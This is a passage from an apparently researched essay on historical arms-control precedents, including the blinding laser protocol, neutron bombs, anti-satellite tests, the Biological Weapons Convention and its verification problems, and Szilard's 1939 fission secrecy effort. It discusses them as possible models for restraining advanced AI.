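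The United States had spent, by some estimates, more than $400 million on the research and had at least five prototypes. It sent two, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991, but troops did not use them. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which weighed 42 pounds and fitted onto an M16 rifle. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 at $85,000 to $100,000 each, and signed the first production contract on 31 August 1995.

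Officially, this laser was for disabling enemy sights and sensors, but the US Army also said it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the beam would blind a soldier looking through ordinary binoculars while leaving the binoculars intact. American military lawyers had already decided in 1988 that blinding enemy soldiers on purpose was legal.

The Chinese state company Norinco was more open about its ZM-87, which it advertised at an arms fair in the Philippines in the spring of 1995. According to the sales leaflet, one of its main uses was to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The weapon weighed nearly 73 pounds with its tripod and could damage the naked eye from two to three kilometres away.

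It is less clear whether lasers had already blinded anyone in war. Human Rights Watch cites a medical study that recorded laser injuries to two Americans in the Gulf War, and a US intelligence assessment that such injuries had very probably occurred in the Iran-Iraq War. But armies also use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these can damage eyes by accident. No confirmed case involved a weapon built to blind, so stage 1 is still the best grade. In the early 1980s, Britain fitted some warships with a laser to dazzle pilots, but later withdrew it.

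### How the United States changed its mind

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973. When it proposed one again in 1986, with Switzerland, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck (1996), who was involved as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes what happened next in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*.

The Red Cross brought together experts in lasers, medicine, psychology and law for four meetings between 1989 and 1991. At one meeting they compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban on blinding lasers argued that soldiers would rather be blinded than killed. The experts expected the weapons to spread, leaving rich countries with an advantage for at most 20 or 30 years, because the lasers would be light and fairly cheap to make. In 1994 the Red Cross published a brochure whose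 cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

An opportunity to ban blinding lasers came when governments agreed to review the 1980 convention that regulated landmines. Most delegates wanted to discuss only mines, but Sweden insisted on wording that left room for new subjects. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit.

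That May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, many previously unknown to the public. The Chinese advertisement became widely known at about the same time. Doswald-Beck thinks the news that two weapons were close to production helped the campaign, because officials could no longer dismiss them as a distant prospect. Members of Congress were also pressing the Pentagon, and 51 of them signed a letter to the defence secretary, William Perry, on 31 July.

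On 1 September, one day after the Army signed its contract, Perry announced that the United States would prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and would support an international ban. Human Rights Watch suspected that officials had worded the policy to protect the laser rifle, which they had always described as a weapon against equipment. But on 5 October, as negotiators in Vienna were settling the treaty's text, the Pentagon ordered the Army to cancel the rifle.

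### What the protocol bans and permits

Governments adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October 1995, and it took effect in 1998. An undated United Nations status list shows 109 parties. The Red Cross celebrated the protocol as the first ban on a weapon before its use in battle since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868, although gas shells had also been banned before such use, in 1899.

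The protocol is narrow:

- **Banned:** using lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently, even if they have other functions, and transferring such weapons to anyone.
- **Required:** taking all feasible precautions to avoid blinding people with other military lasers.
- **Permitted:** developing, making and owning blinding lasers; dazzling people temporarily; measuring distances and guiding weapons; attacking optical equipment; and killing people with lasers.

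Several of these limits came from disputes in Vienna. The Red Cross worried about the word "specifically", because American delegates thought it covered weapons with several functions while the French delegation thought it meant "exclusively". The Red Cross persuaded the delegates to spell out the broader meaning. Ten countries wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident could be charged with war crimes, so the duty to take precautions falls on governments.

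The exemption for optical equipment is the largest loophole. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, concludes that the text prohibits only lasers used against the naked eye. Doswald-Beck disagrees, arguing that blinding someone through binoculars is the direct effect of the attack and can hardly be incidental. She also points out that the United States cancelled its laser rifle even though the exemption seemed to allow it.

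The restraint was partial. Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes but seemed to be turning others, including the laser rifle, into dazzlers. Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends partly on distance, since one that dazzles someone far away may permanently blind someone closer.

### Is the laser ban a good precedent?

In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) argues against using the ban as a model for banning weapons that choose their own targets, as campaigners had proposed. She accepts that the ban on blinding lasers has been very successful, since no party has violated it and no one has used the weapons in war. But she argues that it succeeded because states understood exactly what they were giving up, and it was not much. They kept lasers for aiming, and they could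 often use dazzlers to achieve the same military purpose.

International law favoured a ban on a weapon of this kind because it has long prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* (Carnahan, 1996), a defence of blinding lasers by a former US Air Force lawyer, explains that the legal test compares the suffering with the military advantage. Even a terrible injury can be lawful if an army has no other way to gain that advantage. The Red Cross's argument against lasers would therefore be much weaker against a cruel weapon that was also very effective.

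Supporters of the precedent can reply that these weapons worked and that governments cancelled them. Some American officers wanted them. The Marine Corps ranked a laser to counter enemy optics fourteenth among the 29 kinds of equipment it most needed for close combat. Brigadier General Jack Nix of the Army's infantry school thought lasers would be very valuable in operations requiring minimal force.

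Perry found little support for blinding among top officers, and one of his deputies said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported that the Army had spent $23 million on the laser rifle, but that the Pentagon considered it of little value and too heavy for a soldier to carry with other equipment. Human Rights Watch adds that smoke and dust weaken a laser, and that an operator who misses can't easily tell by how much. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, so it had a reason to play down the weapon's usefulness, but the Pentagon agreed that the weapon was of little use.

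Low value cannot explain the timing, however, because the rifle was just as heavy in August, when the Army ordered it, as it was in October. The policy had changed in the meantime, after months of pressure from campaigners and Congress and with a treaty close to completion. The Pentagon's spokesman also said Perry wanted the United States to take a lead by giving up such weapons. The Army planned another review before full production and might eventually have dropped the laser anyway, but the campaign very probably ended it sooner.

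American self-interest also helped, because US forces relied heavily on binoculars, sights and pilots' eyesight and had much to lose if blinding lasers soon became cheap and common. *Precedent for Preemption*, a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, says this reasoning helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the lasers than if everyone did. The report also concedes that the lasers would not have been "a groundbreaking addition to warfare". The ban shows that a campaign can stop a weapon close to deployment when its military value is modest and rivals could soon copy it.

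### Restraint without a treaty: neutron bombs and satellites

The United States arguably gave up more with the neutron bomb, a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. NATO planners wanted it to stop Soviet tanks in West Germany, because neutrons pass through armour and the smaller blast would spare more of the surrounding towns. Critics called it a weapon that killed people and left buildings standing.

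After protests in Europe, President Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb in 1978. President Reagan ordered production in 1981, but the United States kept the weapons at home and retired them after the Cold War. France and China both tested neutron bombs, and neither is known to have deployed them. No treaty required this restraint, which came at stage 1 and has held.

Commanders had wanted neutron bombs, so giving them up was a real sacrifice. But the United States already had thousands of other nuclear weapons in Europe, and conventional weapons were getting better at destroying tanks. NATO rejected a Soviet offer of a mutual ban, and there is little sign of a tacit bargain between the two sides. Public opinion in allied countries seems to have mattered more.

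Restraint over anti-satellite weapons was more mutual, but it did not last. The Soviet Union last tested its main satellite interceptor in 1982 and announced a moratorium the following year. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 1985, and Congress then restricted further tests. No country destroyed another satellite in a test until China did in 2007. The United States, India and Russia later destroyed their own satellites. Russia's test in November 2021 created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, according to U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021).

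Even during the quiet years, neither side gave up the technology. Stein records that the Soviet interceptor remained in service until 1993, and that engineers also worked on orbital mines and lasers. In 1987 the Soviet Union launched a test platform for a laser weapon, although its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had forbidden any test of the laser itself. The platform fired its engines in the wrong direction and burned up over the Pacific.

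In 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive missile tests against satellites, and more than thirty countries have since made the same promise. Russia and China have not. In Ars Technica's *US Space Command* (2026), the American general in charge of military space operations says that Russia is now fielding operational anti-satellite weapons. No country has yet destroyed another's satellite in war, but countries still own the weapons and could use them within hours.

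### Means, motive and opportunity

The same question came up about many of these cases in an online debate about AI. A writer known as TsviBT posted a list of things that governments had successfully banned before anyone did them. It included nuclear weapons on the seabed and in space, military bases on the moon, missiles in low orbit, mining and territorial claims in Antarctica, human cloning and, with some doubt, blinding lasers. TsviBT described the research behind the list as very shallow, and two of the entries don't fit. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica before the treaty, and the Soviet Union had deployed its partial-orbit missiles before SALT II banned them.

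One critic suspected that, in every example, states had lacked at least one of the means, motive and opportunity to do what was banned. A moon base, for instance, would require a well-established space programme and enormous resources, and would offer little that a country couldn't do more cheaply on Earth. The critic also asked how many of these bans had survived once the thing they forbade became practical or profitable.

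Another critic argued that submarines already did most of what orbital missiles could do. Submarines can get close to a target, attack from many directions and stay hidden until they fire, whereas a satellite is visible through a decent telescope. On this view, the treaties were possible only because generals did not want the weapons.

TsviBT accepted that some examples failed the test but defended others, arguing that blinding lasers were already on sale and that governments had been about to regulate mining in Antarctica when they decided to ban it. The claim about Antarctica is partly right. In 1988 governments agreed on a convention that would have allowed some mining, but Australia and France refused to support it, and a ban followed in 1991. But nobody had found a way to mine there at a profit, so the motive to mine was still hypothetical.

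TsviBT also pointed out that an agreement can itself remove the opportunity. If a treaty discourages a government from developing a weapon, a critic decades later will find that the government lacked the means, and may wrongly conclude that the treaty made no difference. The test is therefore more useful when applied to the moment of agreement. In 1995 the United States and China had the means and opportunity to deploy blinding lasers, and at least a modest motive. In 1971 neither superpower had much motive to put missiles on the seabed.

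TsviBT did not claim that these cases closely resembled a ban on advanced AI, or that such a ban would be easy. TsviBT thought it would also be interesting if a careful study found no precedent for one because every example lacked some important feature.

### Which sacrifices were real

| Restraint | Stage of harm when it began | Outcome | What states gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in Antarctica, 1959 | 1 | Held | Almost nothing |
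| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | 0 | Held, with a possible breach in preparation | Little then, possibly much more now |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | 0 | Held | Almost nothing |
| Neutron bombs, from 1978 | 1 | Held | A weapon that NATO planners wanted, though they had alternatives |
| Partial-orbit missiles, 1979 | 1 | Lapsed | An operational weapon that had lost much of its purpose |
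| Destructive anti-satellite tests, from the 1980s | 1 | Lapsed | Tests, but not the weapons |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | 1 | Held | Working prototypes and a weapon on order |

Antarctica gets stage 1 because several countries had already sent armed parties there. For nuclear explosions alone it would be stage 0.

States made the clearest sacrifices with neutron bombs and blinding lasers. In both cases, governments held back a weapon they had built and some of their own officers wanted. But they did not think either weapon could decide a war, and they kept other ways to do much the same job. Giving up the partial-orbit missile might have been a larger sacrifice in 1967, when the Soviet Union was most worried about American missile defences, but the Soviet Union chose to deploy it then.

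## Biological weapons: can a ban hold when cheating is hard to see?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but gives nobody the right to check that its members comply. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Even so, states have hardly ever attacked anyone with disease since 1945. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because this lull began 27 years before governments signed it. The negotiators knowingly left out inspections. An inspector who looks closely enough at a vaccine factory to rule out a weapon will also learn things its owners have legitimate reasons to keep secret.

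### Did the ban come before harm?

Germany used disease as a weapon in the First World War. Tuovinen, Grunden and colleagues (2026) note in *Chemical and biological weapons* that armies still depended heavily on horses, so German agents mostly tried to infect animals. *Instances of Biowarfare in World War I (1914–1918)* describes a plan against Argentine livestock that supplied Britain and the Indian Army. A submarine carried sugar cubes containing anthrax to the German envoy in Buenos Aires, and 200 mules died in 1917 and 1918. A centenary review, *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, concludes that German attempts to infect animals apparently failed. Both accounts could be right, since losing 200 mules made no difference to a war that used millions of animals.

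There is no good evidence that this sabotage killed any people. The Geneva Protocol's ban on bacteriological weapons, which Poland proposed in 1925, is therefore a better example of early restraint than its ban on gas. It belongs at stage 1 if only human victims count, or at stage 2 if the mules count too. But it is a discouraging precedent, because Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, was spreading plague in China within 15 years.

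The Japanese army's Unit 731, based near Harbin in occupied Manchuria, killed about 3,000 prisoners in experiments, by common estimates. It tested anthrax and other agents on Chinese captives, according to *Anthrax revisited*. In October 1940, Japanese aircraft dropped plague-carrying fleas on the city of Ningbo, where about a hundred people died. *Insects as disease vectors* reports that Japan also used flies infected with cholera. Estimates of the total killed by Japan's attacks range widely, from thousands to several hundred thousand, because Japan destroyed many of its records and epidemics were common in wartime China. During a campaign in 1942, thousands of Japanese soldiers reportedly became infected when they advanced into an area that Japan had contaminated.

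The 1972 convention therefore belongs at stage 3. Someone who accepted only the lowest estimates could argue for stage 2, but even by those estimates, people were harmed before governments banned these weapons.

### Why the United States gave up its germs

The United States began its own programme in 1943 and later gave Unit 731's leaders immunity from prosecution in exchange for their data. By the late 1960s it had a stockpile of several agents and a factory to make more. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the country would give up biological weapons. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that some organisms produce. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years and kept only defensive research.

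Nixon said that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Germs take days to act, wind and sunlight affect them, and commanders had rarely planned to use them. The United States could also deter a biological attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Some advisers saw a further advantage in a ban, because biological weapons were cheaper than nuclear ones and accepting them would help poorer countries threaten the United States. Nixon had political reasons too. People were protesting against American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 an army nerve agent test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep.

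The weapons Nixon gave up may have been useful. He ended the programme just as 25 years of work had come to fruition, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, which discusses Ed Regis's history of the programme. Large trials at sea in the 1960s had persuaded some of the programme's scientists that the weapons would work over wide areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive programme. Lewis's objection that germs may infect the side that releases them applies less to some diseases than to others. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, and it is also stable in storage and suited to large-scale production, according to *Anthrax revisited*.

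The weapons would probably have worked, but they added little to what a country with thousands of nuclear warheads could already do, and this added military value is what matters for restraint. A country without nuclear weapons, or one whose generals had different plans, could judge that value differently from the same facts.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain suggested in 1968 that diplomats deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which seemed harder to ban. The Soviet Union insisted on treating them together until March 1971. The Soviet Union and the United States then submitted identical drafts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

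Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The treaty permits organisms only in types and amounts that have a peaceful justification, such as making vaccines. Because it applies this test to any organism instead of listing forbidden ones, it also covers pathogens that don't exist yet. But this makes legality depend on purpose, which an inspector can't determine by examining the organism alone.

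An early British draft of the ban would have let the United Nations investigate reports that a country had used biological weapons. The final text dropped this and directed complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the half-century since, only Russia has formally lodged a complaint there. It did so in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and its proposal for an investigation won two votes out of fifteen.

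American officials accepted these terms even though they knew that the Soviet Union would refuse intrusive inspections, as it had in the test ban talks, and that inspectors would struggle to tell a weapons laboratory from a medical one. They had just decided that biological weapons were of little use to the United States, and they assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat.

### The Soviet programme

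Soviet leaders reached the opposite conclusion and, after signing the treaty, expanded a biological weapons programme that dated from the 1920s. In 1973 and 1974 they set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was officially part of the civilian drug industry. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. It prepared several lethal pathogens as weapons, including those that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox, and could make some of them by the ton.

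In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which can also cause anthrax. The following year the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, but outside experts disagreed about who was right. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to give up biological weapons, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible.

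Meselson's team settled the question only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Visiting in 1992 and 1993, the researchers interviewed families and worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Tainted meat would not have produced this pattern. Establishing the cause of dozens of deaths in a large city had taken more than a decade, so a programme without accidents could presumably have stayed hidden for longer.

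Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and that the offensive programme had continued for years in breach of the treaty, and he ordered the programme to stop.

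That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits broke down within a few years. Russia demanded access to Western drug companies in return for access to its laboratories, and the companies disliked having Russian visitors. The Russian military never opened its main biological laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has said it believes Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

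### The failed protocol and the talks of 2026

After the Soviet revelations and the discovery of a biological programme in Iraq, members of the convention tried to add inspections, and in 1995 they began negotiating a legally binding protocol. By spring 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant facilities, accept occasional visits to them, and submit to an investigation if another member raised a serious suspicion.

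The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits would not catch cheats and would endanger American biodefence and the secrets of its drug companies. The first objection has some merit, since a government with a secret laboratory would be unlikely to declare it. Supporters of the protocol replied that declarations would still force a cheat to keep a false story consistent over many years, and that an inconsistency could justify an investigation. That December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their conference.

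Daley, who raises the same problem for monitoring AI computing power, attributes the protocol's failure partly to "ordinary politics", including disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the US government had secretly tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and built a small germ factory from equipment on the open market. Officials called this work defensive, and it may have been, but an inspector would have had difficulty telling.

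The convention now has 189 members, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). A working group has spent four years on proposals to strengthen it, and verification is one of seven topics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates made progress in August 2026 on a body to review new science but remained divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and equipment. Some countries want easier access for peaceful research, and others want to keep the right to refuse transfers.

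After the August session, the group had only five days of negotiation left before it had to complete its report for a 2027 review conference. When the group met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

### When inspectors see too much

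Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer an explanation that applies well beyond biological weapons. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals that both cut their weapons could save money and keep the same balance of power, so it is puzzling that they seldom agree to do so. Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat, is incomplete, because a government can prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

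Inspectors may see more than what they came to check. Someone who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to let the inspecting side see enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also prevent that side from learning so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which they call the security requirement.

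A simple example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose that country B promises country A not to build a weapon. If B cheats successfully, it gains 40 points. If A catches it, B loses 20, because the deal ends and A punishes it. Where *p* is the chance of getting caught, B's expected gain from cheating is

40(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 40 − 60*p*.

B will keep its promise only if *p* is at least two-thirds. A's spies and satellites alone give it a 20% chance of catching B, and inspections raise that chance steadily to 100% as they approach full access to B's territory.

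The deal is worth 8 points to A. But A could also use what its inspectors learn to attack B or to gain an edge in an arms race. The value of that option rises steadily from 0 points without inspections to 20 with full access. Once it exceeds 8, B can no longer trust A to keep the deal.

| Inspectors' access | Chance of catching B | B's gain from cheating | A's gain from exploiting what it learns | Who breaks the deal |
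|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 28 | 0 | B |
| 25% | 40% | 16 | 5 | B |
| 50% | 60% | 4 | 10 | Both |
| 75% | 80% | −8 | 15 | A |
| Full | 100% | −20 | 20 | A |

B stays honest only if inspectors have at least 58% of full access, and A stays honest only if they have at most 40%. No level of access keeps both honest, even though each country would rather have a deal that both kept than no deal.

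Changing one number at a time shows what could rescue the agreement:

- **Better spying from outside.** If A's satellites alone had a 70% chance of catching B, the two could agree without any inspections.
- **Less revealing inspections.** If full access gave A only 10 points' worth of useful secrets, A would stay honest up to 80% access, and any level between 58% and 80% would work.
- **A less tempting weapon.** If successful cheating gained B only 5 points, a 20% chance of getting caught would deter it, and A already has that.

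Coe and Vaynman's model has the same structure but adds repeated bargaining over many periods. One of its more surprising results is that if inspections revealed nothing else of military use, the two sides could always find a deal by making inspections thorough enough, however tempting the weapon was.

In 1972, American officials thought they were dealing with roughly the less tempting weapon. If the Soviet Union had as little to gain from biological weapons as they believed, a treaty without inspections was sensible. But Soviet leaders evidently thought they had much more to gain. The Americans had misjudged how much their rival wanted the weapons, and no wording in the treaty could have corrected that mistake.

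Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's main example of a deal that inspections could not make work. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched the country for banned weapons. Iraq hid most of its biological programme from them until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. His fear had some basis, because American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. But Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to obstruct the inspectors.

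The evidence from the years between the world wars is easier to interpret. Britain resisted inspections of its forces because inspectors would have seen its weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit their battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures how important their cases are, but not how much spending the fear of revealing secrets caused, since rivals have other reasons to arm.

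### Silos and fermenters

How many secrets an inspection exposes depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates weapons on two scales. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspections are more necessary when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but more dangerous when the technology is widely used, because inspectors then come across more secrets.

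| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Missile silos: satellites can find them, and inspectors would learn little about anything else | Uranium enrichment plants: only inspectors can tell, but they learn little beyond nuclear matters |
| Many uses | Warships: inspectors would learn a lot, but outsiders can count the ships without them | Fermenters: only inspectors can tell, and they would learn a lot |

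A missile silo is close to ideal for arms control because it is large, stays in one place and has no civilian purpose. But as Daley points out, the same fermenter (a tank for growing microbes) may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Its owner can switch between them quickly, and the rest of the building may be full of valuable trade secrets.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but both launched their missiles and space rockets from similar-looking pads, so the United States asked for inspections and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting missiles into silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. American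 spy satellites had also improved, which could also explain the change, but Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 intelligence report that emphasised how different the rockets themselves had become. Better satellites and more distinct rockets probably both helped.

By contrast, talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle.

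Vaynman and Volpe apply their scales to 24 technologies, splitting some by period to make 29 cases. Five cases fall into what they call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, and biotechnology since 1953. Of the five, only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for their theory because its verification problems left it so flawed.

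It is hard to count the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 members, as support for a theory that such treaties do not get made. The dates also fit the theory poorly. Vaynman and Volpe start biotechnology's modern period with the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, but scientists first spliced genes in the 1970s, and the industry grew up afterwards. There were far fewer commercial secrets to protect in 1972 than in 2001, yet the 1972 treaty had no inspections. Soviet secrecy and American indifference explain the lack of inspections better than the structure of the industry does.

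Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as niche weapons based on technology that civilians use throughout the economy. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, unlike the biological weapons treaty, has inspectors who visit private factories. The main difference seems to have been how much companies had to lose. By the 1990s the chemical industry was mature and used to regulation, and it had few processes that a competitor would pay to see. Biotechnology companies depended on discoveries that rivals could copy, and American firms lobbied hard against inspections. The number of places that use a technology therefore seems to matter less than how valuable their secrets are and how easily inspections could expose them.

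Inspections can also benefit the country that accepts them. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They accepted inspections anyway, partly because these would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb and so give the Soviets less reason to attack.

### How much has the treaty prevented?

Guterres said in December 2026 that the convention had helped to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than 50 years. The record of attacks only weakly supports this claim. No government has carried out a large, confirmed biological attack since Japan's defeat in 1945. The most likely smaller exception is Rhodesia, whose security forces reportedly contaminated water with cholera in the 1970s. But states could legally own biological weapons for the first 27 years after 1945, and the several that did refrained from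 using them during that time too.

Other explanations apply to both periods. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, and using them risks nuclear retaliation, all of which already counted against them in 1969. The 1925 ban on use and widespread revulsion probably also contributed. The Soviet Union ignored the 1972 treaty but still did not use biological weapons, so something other than that treaty must have restrained it.

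The convention may have done more to limit how many countries own such weapons. The evidence is mixed here too, because Britain and the United States had given up their offensive programmes before signing. *Anthrax revisited* reports that at least eight countries are believed or known to have had programmes that included anthrax up to the 1990s. No government admits to having one today. A ban on possession makes it hard to train troops with a weapon, display it or sell it openly, which probably discourages governments with only a mild interest in it.

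The Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq clearly cheated while members of the treaty. South Africa ran a small programme in the 1980s and early 1990s, and Iraq hid its programme after joining in 1991. The treaty's own procedures exposed none of the three. They came to light through defectors, a lost war and the end of apartheid, so three is a minimum. If a secret programme has a 50% chance of exposure, a rough estimate of the total is six. If the chance is 20%, the estimate is about 15.

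Even 15 violators would be only 8% of the treaty's 189 members. But most members never had both the means and a reason to build biological weapons, so complying was easy for them in the way that Downs and colleagues describe. If, say, 30 countries had both, the same estimates would mean that 20% to 50% of them cheated. The treaty merits the grade *held with serious violations*, though the extent of the violations is less certain than for any agreement that inspectors can check.

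Even without inspections, violating the convention had consequences for the Soviet Union. It had to hide its weapons work inside a civilian industry and blame the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. The laboratories would have been legal without the convention, so it gave Britain and the United States grounds to act when the defector Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the program. They could demand that Gorbachev keep a promise his country had already made.

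## Gene splicing, embryo editing and mirror life: can scientists pause their own work?

Scientists can restrain a technology earlier than diplomats can, because they usually know about it first. They have paused their own work several times, mostly briefly and intending to resume it. In 1939 physicists tried and failed to keep the discoveries behind the atomic bomb out of the journals. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments for seven months in 1974 and 1975, and flu researchers paused some of theirs for a year from 2012. Norms against cloning people and against starting pregnancies with edited embryos have lasted much longer, though a Chinese researcher broke the norm on edited embryos in 2018. Since December 2024, biologists have been trying to stop anyone from creating mirror life, which is probably at least a decade away and would consist of organisms built from mirror images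 of life's normal molecules.

### Szilard and the fission papers

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. Leo Szilard began worrying about this in 1933, before anyone knew which element could sustain such a reaction. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind then.

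The discovery of uranium fission, announced in January 1939, made the danger more concrete. A bomb was conceivable only if each split atom released enough neutrons to split others, and teams in Paris and New York set out to measure how many were released. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct what followed. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission work but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

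The exact number of neutrons was still unpublished, and Szilard thought it worth protecting. Fermi had first responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to accept the majority's decision and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but that the journals not print them. Manuscripts would circulate only among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

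Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They thought the French might lose money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first, and that copies would probably leak to Germany anyway. An American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already published the same result, which made the plan look too late.

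On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Szilard's plan required every capable laboratory to keep its results secret. If each of *n* groups independently keeps a secret with probability *q*, the chance that all of them keep it is *qⁿ*. For seven groups that are each 90% reliable, that chance is only 48%. In practice their decisions were linked, which made things worse, because once the French had published, Fermi saw no sense in holding back.

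Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but Americans continued to publish. In 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back one that pointed to plutonium. Szilard recalled that Fermi "really lost his temper" when asked to withhold his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but Fermi complied after a senior colleague intervened. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and rejected it as a reactor material, a mistake that Fermi's result might have corrected.

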